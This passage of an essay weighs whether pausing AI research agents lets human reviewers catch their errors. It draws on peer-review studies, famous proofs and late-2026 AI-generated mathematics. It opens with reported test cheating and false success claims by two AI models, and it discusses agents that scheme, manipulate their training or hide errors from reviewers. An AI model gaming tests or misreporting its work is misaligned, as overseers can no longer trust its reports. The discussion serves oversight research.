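Bowkis and colleagues give examples of ordinary errors and dishonesty. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are from earlier in 2026, and the tasks were extreme. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. The figures show that agents can produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it.

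**Sound papers can add up to a false conclusion.** Ten papers by agents might each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together they make the risk look low if their evidence is treated as independent, but all ten may rely on the same theory of agent behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers start with even odds that the new agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent results multiply the odds that it is not scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the risk to about 0.1%. Suppose instead that after reading the papers, reviewers still see a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%, about fifty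 times higher. Further papers that assume the same theory can't bring it below 5%.

A reviewer could spend 80 hours on each of the ten papers and find nothing wrong if the mistake lies in how someone combined them. Those hours would be better spent checking the theory the papers share for errors, provided that somebody knows they share it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers will miss some connections if they compare papers two at a time, and that new connections can appear suddenly. For instance, if an agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

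Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, since copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set during training) and training data. They don't estimate how much worse.

**Later correction may come too late.** Most sciences can recover from poor judgement because somebody eventually tests a wrong idea and it fails. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the test that exposes a wrong idea could be the deployment of a misaligned AI, which might do its damage before anyone traced the error.

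This is persuasive for the last decision before a dangerous system goes into use, but less so for the many smaller errors before it. A company can try a method on weaker models or watch a system in limited use, and correct its mistakes if the results are poor. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on models below human level, but they doubt whether what researchers learn will apply to stronger ones.

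If mistakes can't be reversed after deployment, the case for a pause on use looks stronger, because reviewers have to find them beforehand. But if the earlier steps of the argument are right, reviewers may miss them even then. A company that believed the whole argument would have good reason to hold back a system, but little reason to feel safer just because the review was finished.

### What reviewers find in about two hours

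Researchers have measured detection rates by planting errors in papers and counting how many of the errors reviewers report. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average significantly.

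*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the major errors in each paper. Reviewers can recommend rejection without listing every problem, so their reports may understate what they noticed.

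These results are bad for anyone who relies on ordinary peer review, but they are less informative about a pause because the reviews were short. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 117 minutes if they had received training and about 109 if they had not. A detection rate of 29% after two hours fits a reviewer with p_max = 0.95 and τ = 5.5 hours, who would find 73% of the errors in a full working day. It fits a reviewer with p_max = 0.30 and τ = 0.6 hours equally well, and that reviewer would never find more than 30%.

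Some details suggest that time wasn't the reviewers' only limit. They were best at finding biased randomisation, a textbook fault in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper found it. Reviewers were much worse at finding errors in the study's context, which a reader may not recognise without knowing the surrounding research.

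The reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently better than others or worked harder, though it's impossible to tell which from the totals.

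Reviewers who attended a workshop or studied a teaching package found significantly more major errors than the control group on the next test, according to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes new forms of peer review. They spent no more time, so the training had improved how they read. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. These results give no reason to expect much from a few days of preparation, though a short course is a weak test of whether people can learn to review difficult work.

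### Slower reading of code

Software engineering has better evidence that time helps. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs, whose developers followed a disciplined personal routine that included reviewing their own work. Even after accounting for the developers' ability, they found that review speed had a significant effect on the share of defects removed. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

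These reviewers had written the programs themselves, so they already knew what each part was for. Someone reviewing an agent's code lacks that knowledge. The reviewers were therefore close to the time-limited case, but they still missed almost half of the code defects. A rate of 200 lines an hour is also slow for automated research, since a change of 10,000 lines would take 50 hours to review.

The number of defects found can also make a review look more thorough than it was. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* Three quarters of the defects did not affect the software's visible behaviour. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change, but a safety reviewer who reports forty such defects may still have missed one that invalidates the experiment.

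### The Kepler conjecture: sixteen years of checking

Reviewers in mathematics have sometimes had years to check a proof. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, with a long text and extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The proof was published in full nearly eight years after submission.

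The referees could follow the proof. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), they checked many specific assertions, found them essentially correct each time, and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But the proof contained more than they could check reliably, so the journal published it without complete certification. On the curve, this was mainly a time limit with a very large τ.

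Hales responded to the delay with a project to produce a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked back to the foundational axioms. An international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the proof of a central inequality called the main estimate. The referees had missed this error, though they were strongly convinced that the proof was correct. The error could be repaired, and the conjecture was still true.

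More time did work in the end, although little of it went into rereading the original text. Hales rewrote the argument instead. The revised text at one point grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then, in 2007, Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space into cells, which made the text much shorter but required longer computer calculations. Each week Hales asked whether revising the mathematics or formalising it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he concluded that revising would. The team formally verified the revised proof rather than the original.

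Computer checking has since become far faster. In November 2026, the teams behind the proof checker Lean certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its announcement, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). People still need to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, as the mathematics blog Xena explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but a proof's length alone is no longer the obstacle it was for Hales's referees.

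### Mochizuki's proof: fourteen years without agreement

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. The proof uses inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, an elaborate theory he had developed. Other mathematicians had to learn the theory before they could judge the proof, and many of those who tried could not see how it worked.

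In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture failed at a central step, Corollary 3.12. Most of the field accepted this and lost interest, according to the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, and support for the proof shrank to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, replied that the sceptics had not done the two years of continuous study the theory required. Another post on the same blog, *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, objected that a clear technical answer to the criticism would have done more to change minds.

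Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. According to Joshi, the proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure, but Mochizuki never adequately established that they exist. Joshi also holds that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions can't exist.

Project LANA, a group at ZEN University in Japan, is trying to prepare IUT for checking in Lean. It began preparations in autumn 2023 and has discussed the theory with Mochizuki. In July 2026, many of its members still found it unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. According to the ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group can't yet tell whether there is a real gap or its members don't understand the theory deeply enough.

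Reviewers face that uncertainty when their work is limited by comprehension. A reviewer who is stuck on a step can't tell whether the argument is missing or they have failed to grasp it, and neither can the manager waiting for the verdict. If Scholze and Stix are right, time did help, because these two exceptionally able reviewers found the flaw six years after the proof appeared. Some of those involved still haven't accepted it.

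A proof checker doesn't remove this obstacle, because someone has to understand an argument well enough to write it in formal language. Once someone does, the work can go quickly. According to the ZEN Mathematics Center, Scholze challenged others in December 2020 to formalise a difficult piece of contemporary mathematics, and a team finished doing so in Lean by July 2022. Mochizuki now wants to use Lean too, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents it as a tool for communication as well as verification.

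The conjecture may soon have a different proof. On December 7, 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working heavily with Claude, had proved the conjecture and many other results. Raw Story reported that they released the formal statements first and that Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon. A correct proof would settle whether the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki's argument works.

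### Whether reviewers can learn what they can't yet follow

A supporter of pauses can reply that p_max isn't fixed, because people can learn new theories and a pause could give them months to do so. On this view, comprehension-limited review is time-limited review that needs more time, and reviewers should spend that time studying before they return to the outputs.

The reply is right about many cases, and the gain can be large. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 hours, p_max = 0.15 and τ = 5 hours, and every output has one serious flaw. Reading 100 outputs for 10 hours each would uncover about 13 flaws. If 500 hours of study raised p_max to 0.60, the reviewer could read only 50 outputs in the remaining time but would find about 26 flaws. With these invented numbers, the reviewer finds more flaws by studying first as long as the study takes less than 750 hours. The knowledge also stays useful after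 the pause, at least until the agents change their methods.

It is hard to know whether study would raise p_max that much. It probably would where a teacher or a clear account exists, or where the reviewer can test an idea and see it fail. The Kepler proof became easier to check after its author and others spent years simplifying it. Project LANA has had nearly three years and a living author to question, but is still unsure about the crucial step.

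Reviewers are less likely to improve at hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. Somebody who assesses ten models for hidden objectives and never learns which assessments were correct may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of feedback for research on this problem: tasks that are difficult for a novice but easy for an expert, and completed research projects whose results the agents have not seen. Reviewers could train on the same material, but it is unknown whether their skill would carry over to questions that no expert can answer.

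Better procedures could also help. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, and having people debate the work in a structured way. They expect these measures to fall short, and look instead to scalable oversight, a family of methods that often break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. But some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, and current methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. It is still unclear whether the parts would be easier to judge than the whole.

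### Telling the two limits apart

Before a laboratory stops its agents, it can find out whether its reviewers are limited by time or by comprehension. The most direct way is to plant errors, as the medical journals did, and also vary the time reviewers get. Suppose the laboratory hides one serious flaw in each of 40 outputs, and gives reviewers 10 hours for each of 20 outputs and 80 hours for each of the other 20. Reviewers like the time-limited one in the table would find about 4 flaws in the first group and 16 in the second, while reviewers like the comprehension-limited one would find about 3 in each. The experiment would take 1,800 hours, or nine weeks for a staff with 200 hours a week. That is a lot of time, but much less than a 90-week pause that turns out to be useless.

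The result is only as good as the planted errors. People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, and these are probably easier to find than errors that have already survived training against human approval. One of Bowkis and colleagues' proposals is closer to the real problem. A red team has an agent hide errors in a body of research, and a blue team tries to catch them with help from other agents. A good score would still only show that reviewers can catch the errors this agent was able to hide, but a poor score that doesn't improve with more time is a clear warning.

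An easier test is to have someone spend much longer reviewing a few real outputs that have already passed review. If the longer review uncovers serious flaws, the first review was too short. If it uncovers nothing, the work may be sound or the reader may be unable to see its flaws, and the laboratory can't tell which without planted errors. The second reader should also work differently from the first, for instance by rebuilding the experiment from its description, because two people with the same training who read the same text are likely to miss the same things.

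The laboratory can also ask reviewers to explain the work without the report in front of them: why the method should succeed, which assumption matters most and what would happen without it. Because a reviewer can repeat an agent's explanation without noticing that it is wrong, the laboratory can also ask for predictions, which are harder to fake. If the agent claims that a training method made a model more honest, the reviewer can write down how the model will behave on a new test before running the test. If the predictions keep failing, either the reviewer has not understood the result or the result is not what the agent claimed. When reviewers can't explain a step, they can identify it, as Project LANA did with Corollary 3.12, so that others know where to direct their questions.

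## AI-generated mathematics in late 2026: checked quickly, understood slowly

Mathematics is the best place to test whether reviewers find errors when they have enough time, because a computer can verify a formal proof before anyone understands it. In most other research, reviewers have to understand a result before they can vouch for it.

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only at complex numbers with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge also proved the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros play the same role for primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians call this the Generalized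 Riemann Hypothesis (GRH), though the name often covers wider families of functions too.

Alpöge published the proof without a paper, as 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines and no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. At 200 lines an hour, the recommended speed for reviewing ordinary code, one person would need 85,000 hours to read the release, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

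### What the checkers established in a day

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and no other? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

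Only the first question required human judgement. Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. In ordinary notation, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are well-understood exceptions, and the function has no finite value at s = 1. A number theorist can quickly read that definition and the few it depends on.

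Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the other checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and dozens of people later repeated the result. Compiling doesn't show that a proof is complete, because Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved or add a new axiom. Sutherland therefore listed the axioms behind the five main theorems, where any skipped step would appear, and found only Lean's three standard ones.

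The third question matters because the code could redefine a term so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but states something easier, a trick that would be easy to hide in 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statements and used only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent programs compared those statements with what Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match.

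The last question concerns the kernel, the small program at the core of Lean that checks every logical step. Several people had independently written other kernels, some in other programming languages, and these also accepted the proof. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64. The faster one comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Maier notes that some of the code skipped Lean's usual preliminary checks, which left the kernel as the only safeguard and made the independent kernels more important.

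A few slow runs had not finished by November 22, but Lean's own kernel had by then accepted every file separately. None of these checks required anyone to read the argument, so checking correctness did not depend on reviewers having enough time or being able to understand the proof.

### A readable draft of the same theorem

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of GRH that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year to post it, and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

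New readers with different tools reported in hours what had not become public during months of careful reading. This isn't a clean comparison between AI and expert reading, because Conrad may already have had doubts that he kept private, and the posting brought in many readers at once. Objections from AI also need checking, as those of the agents in the alphaXiv experiment did.

Masullo had written his draft in the language that number theorists read every day, but it was still unclear after all that time whether the draft was correct, whereas Alpöge's proof was clearly correct within a day even though hardly anyone could read it.

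### Six days of trying to understand it

On November 20, Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The first two, which Alpöge worked on with other mathematicians, showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, one for fluids without friction and one for fluids with it. The frictionless case had a proof that people could read. The case with friction had a clear strategy, to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean. All three had formal proofs, so the ranking reflected only how well people understood them.

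Tao expected the third to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to ask was one advantage. That advantage was limited at first. Experts could not understand the broad outline in Alpöge's announcement, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Volunteers nevertheless mapped the proof by the end of the day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into fourteen components and three main steps. Roughly, the first step takes a weighted count of the primes up to x, subtracts the expected value, and shows that combinations of such differences stay below about x^(1/2+ε) throughout certain long stretches of numbers, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The second step shows that a zero with real part θ greater than 1/2 would make the difference reach about x^θ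 somewhere in those stretches, contradicting the bound. The third step uses symmetry to rule out zeros with real part less than 1/2, since each would have a partner with real part greater than 1/2.

Specialists already understood methods like those in the second and third steps. The first step is the difficult one. It draws on several advanced areas of number theory and uses a chain of about √x constructions called theta lifts.

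Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran into the same difficulty. With the help of three AI systems, he wrote a guide for the zeta function alone, which grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. He describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates that he proves using theorems in the literature. He leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which he proves outright.

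Two days of work had therefore produced a good explanation of the easier parts and a list of what was missing. The list helps reviewers because a specialist can now study one of its thirteen statements without learning the whole proof. At first, nobody could have told that specialist where to start.

### How Claude helped to shorten the proof

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the original. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take 380 hours, or less than ten working weeks. Sernau also posted a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, that is meant to be easier to follow.

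Rubinstein reported the next day that the compact version had passed every check, including a full run of the official comparison tool, which took five hours and used six kernels. The same tool was still running on the original proof two days after the proof's release.

A formal checker makes this kind of rewriting safe. Someone who shortens a proof can run the checker after each change, and if they have cut something essential, the proof fails. They don't have to trust the AI that suggested the cut or understand why it works. With an ordinary written proof, a person has to review every simplification.

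In the Kepler case, shortening the argument took years and depended on people finding better ideas. This time, AI did much of the shortening in under a week. But a reader still needs to know the number theory behind those 76,000 lines, and can see that each line follows from earlier ones without understanding why anyone would take that route. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge expects massive simplification and plans a proper write-up and talks. The new version supports his optimism that the argument can be made shorter, but it is weaker evidence about how long the ideas will take to learn.

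Other mathematicians organised to do that slower work. On November 24, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed G.R.H. Polymath, an open online collaboration. *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked* (Torres, 2026) lists its four goals: combine the scattered efforts to check and simplify the proof, produce a version that people can read, organise the related literature, and study the proof's new mathematics. A computer can confirm success only at the first goal, so mathematicians have to decide when an explanation is good enough for the other three.

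### Using a theorem before anyone can explain it

People could already use the result while that work went on. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which states that

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every whole number n above 5,040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians had long known this to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The combined proof also passed the official comparison. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that use only its statement no longer need that assumption. A pause on use until someone understood the proof would have delayed such results without making them any more reliable.

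Tao has suggested a stricter standard for publication. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if it had been formally verified. By that standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it.

The rule has a good rationale, because mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and authors have less reason to do the tedious work of explaining if they get full credit without it. But if Alpöge had kept the code private until he could give such a talk, the people who mapped it and wrote guides to it could not have started. The rule makes more sense as a condition for journal acceptance than for release. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, has chosen a middle course. According to Quanta Magazine, it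 requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand.

### OpenAI's October release

The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most AI-generated results get much less attention, so the large set that OpenAI published on October 6 is a better guide to what happens to them.

Reports differ on its size, mainly because some count results and others count manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 722 papers on 372 open problems, while *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in 719 files. The difference of three matches the number of manuscripts OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The common descriptions "more than 350 findings" and "over 700 papers" round the same totals. Quanta Magazine later gave a count of 377 results, and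 the extra five may be later additions.

OpenAI says its model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Reviewing them takes far more work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton expected the checking and digesting to take months. If each result took a specialist a month, the whole set would take 31 working years, or one month if shared among 372 specialists. Mathematics has enough people for that, provided each problem has a willing expert and nothing comparable arrives in the meantime. OpenAI posted three more results on October 26 and another major one on November 24.

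Only 42% of the results, or about 156, came with complete formal proofs in Lean, which left more than 200 for people to check in some other way. By October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements for the 156 matched the original problems. On November 12, Buzzard noted that many of the October results had still not gone through his tests. The programs can run in minutes or hours, but somebody has to start them, and somebody who knows the problem has to read the statement. No large group of volunteers formed to do that for most of these results.

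OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen others in the first days, 2.4% in total. The share with errors could be higher, since few people had read any of the manuscripts closely. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

The papers' dependence on one another is a greater concern. One 62-page manuscript answers a famous question with a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed either. If one of those results is wrong, the proof fails even if reviewers find no error in the manuscript itself.

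Poor writing made all of this slower. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "some tremendous ideas" in the papers but called them "atrociously written", and noted that some were wrong. A reader stuck on such a paper cannot tell whether the mathematics is hard or the explanation is bad until someone explains it better. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) launched *oai-math-revised*, a volunteer project to rewrite the manuscripts and complete their citations. In November, other mathematicians opened MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. Both efforts take time from specialists who would otherwise be checking proofs.

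### Prompt release, with help for readers

A week before OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians recommended how companies should publish results that nobody understands yet, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026). The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked the mathematical community for advice and received more than 600 replies.

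The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. A company that publishes work no human understands must then support people who try to understand it, including with money. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who receives the money, so that mathematicians rather than companies direct the effort.

AGMAI also asks companies to do as much of the preparation as they can. They should search the literature for related ideas, use a model to rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, formalize proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what remains informal. For each result, they should publish the prompts, the time taken, the cost, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI met some of these requests a week later by publishing Lean proofs for 42% of its results and reporting how many problems it had tried. But it published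 prompts for only ten results, and the style and citations fell well short.

In effect, the group rejects a pause on release. The Riemann case illustrates why, since outsiders began to map the proof within hours of getting it. While a company holds a result back, only its own staff can work on understanding it, and they may not include the right experts. A delay helps if the company uses it to improve the write-up, but otherwise it adds little.

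Yet in the same document, the group asks for something close to a pause on production. It asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. This is compatible with the group's other request, which concerns results that already exist, because it concerns who should be able to produce the next ones.

Other critics objected more strongly to the companies' conduct. Wilton compared the October release to a tsunami that left mathematicians no time to prepare, and accused OpenAI of washing away the community's structures for financial gain. Huiberts argued that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of it, and that OpenAI had left this work to everyone else. On that view, companies should be held to the same standard as people, who must revise a badly explained paper before a journal accepts it. Calegari doubted that mathematicians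 could do much about companies of that size, and preferred that the field change how it hires, publishes and trains students.

These disagreements affect who should be responsible for the review backlog. If explaining results is the producer's job, a company that can't explain its results has a reason to produce fewer of them or spend more on making them clear. If that job is left to readers, the company has almost no added expense from producing more, and readers face a growing backlog.

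### What a formal check leaves out

A certificate from Lean covers the formal statement and the formal proof, but not an accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen made this point in October 2026, in a paper on AI systems that translate written proofs into Lean. According to Torres's summary, they showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, does not correspond to the written proof. A system that has to produce code that compiles can prove the theorem another way and leave a gap in the written argument. The theorem is then true, but a reader who trusts the paper because of the certificate may learn an argument that doesn't work.

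Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof, but it returns as soon as people write one. Although Lean verifies the code, a reader of a guide written with AI still has to check that the guide gives the same argument.

The theorem stated in a paper can also be broader than the formal one. When OpenAI proved in November that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, its paper covered algorithms that use division. According to Torres, the Lean statement covered only algorithms without it. Volker Strassen's classical work on removing divisions probably closes that gap, but a person has to know that work and apply it outside the checked code.

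### Why alignment research can't rely on the same method

Some alignment research has partial equivalents of a proof checker, such as programs that rerun an experiment or test whether the code matches its description in the report.

The equivalence fails when an agent shortens a report. If it condenses a 200-page report on a model's honesty to ten pages, it might leave out the one experiment that didn't fit the conclusion. No program can confirm that the ten pages support the same conclusion as the original, so a careful reviewer has to read the long version or trust the agent. AI can still make the report easier to read, though reviewers may then be more likely to miss a mistake.

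AI research also has a less stable subject than mathematics does. The Riemann hypothesis will mean the same thing in ten years, so mathematicians can keep studying the proof for as long as they like. A finding about how one AI model behaves may not hold for the company's next model. If reviewers need a year to understand the finding, they may end up explaining a model that nobody uses any more.

Above all, alignment researchers can't yet answer Buzzard's first question. Number theorists have agreed since the 19th century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and its formal version takes only a few lines. Because they understood those lines, they didn't need to read the 17 million lines of proof. A company that wants to know whether a model is honest, or whether it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, has no such statement to put into Lean. Researchers could write a formal definition of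 honesty and have a computer prove that a model satisfies it, but they would still have to judge whether the definition captures what they meant, and human judgement is least reliable on questions of that kind.

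## Triage: choosing what to read when most will go unread

When agents produce many times more than people can review and no computer can certify the results, people will never read most outputs carefully. A laboratory could still pause to sort the unread outputs and read a few closely, which is a more modest goal than clearing the backlog. The value of such a pause depends on which outputs the reviewers choose to read.

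Sorting takes time too. In the earlier example, 900 outputs were waiting and the staff had 200 hours a week, so sorting them at an hour each would take four and a half weeks. After that, the outputs that need deep review must still be few enough for the staff to keep up (sλ ≤ μ).

### What to sort by

Reviewers can rank outputs by how likely each is to contain a serious error, how much harm the error would do, or how many later outputs and decisions depend on that output, and these rankings can differ sharply.

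The table lists ten hypothetical outputs at a company that is about to release a model. The training method, the three repeats, the summary and the release recommendation all rely on the test for deception. The recommendation also relies on the training method and the summary. An output is wrong if it, or anything it relies on, has a serious flaw. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| Output | Chance of a serious flaw | Harm if wrong | Outputs that rely on it | Expected harm removed by reading it alone |
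|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for deception | 15% | 2 | 6 | 11.0 |
| Training method that lowers deception | 10% | 10 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Repeat of the test on a smaller model | 10% | 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repeat of the test in French | 10% | 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repeat of the test in long conversations | 20% | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Summary of the new model's test results | 5% | 6 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten charting tool | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
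| Literature survey | 30% | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Faster training code | 25% | 8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Recommendation to release the model | 10% | 60 | 0 | 4.4 |

The charting tool is the most likely to be wrong, an error in the release recommendation would do the most harm, and the test has the most outputs relying on it. The last column combines these factors, assuming that a reviewer finds and corrects any flaw in what they read. The test ranks well above the others because correcting it also protects the six outputs built on it.

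Reviewing the test reduces the risk of a wrong release recommendation even more than reviewing the recommendation itself does. The recommendation starts with a 35% chance of being wrong, through its own flaws or those of the work it relies on. Reviewing only the recommendation lowers that to 27%, while reviewing only the test lowers it to 23%.

Suppose reviewers have time to read four outputs, and the total expected harm before they start is about 31 units. Reading the four most likely to have a flaw leaves 27. Reading the four that would do the most harm if flawed leaves 16, because the test is not among them. Reading the test, the training method, the summary and the recommendation leaves about 5.

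Starting with the test can also save work. If it is broken, reviewers can put the other six aside until agents have redone them. Pausing production helps here because agents that kept running might produce another fifty outputs that rely on the test before the reviewer found a problem.

A realistic ranking would also account for how many hours each review takes and the share of flaws the reviewer would find. If the test took 80 hours to review and the training method took 20, the reviewer would remove more harm per hour by starting with the training method. If a reviewer could find only 15% of the flaws in a release recommendation, reading it would remove 0.7 units of harm instead of 4.4. When nobody can judge an important output, reading it is a poor use of time, but there is good reason to delay the decision that depends on it.

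People can count many of the dependencies from citations, shared code and shared data, and someone who knows the company's plans can estimate the harm. The chance of a flaw is the hardest to estimate, because training tends to remove the mistakes that a quick look would catch. That chance may matter least, though, because adding up the harm from each output and everything built on it would select the same four even if all ten were equally likely to have a flaw.

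Bowkis and colleagues describe a key result similar to the deception test. People still design most of the metrics that agents try to improve, but agents may eventually design their own. A flaw in such a metric would affect all later research that optimises against it.

### Why ambition and polish stop being useful signals

Someone with an hour for each output will be tempted to judge it by its length, clarity and ambition. These used to be some evidence of quality because they took effort, and able researchers could produce them more easily. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) uses an economic model of peer review to work out what happens when they take little effort to produce.

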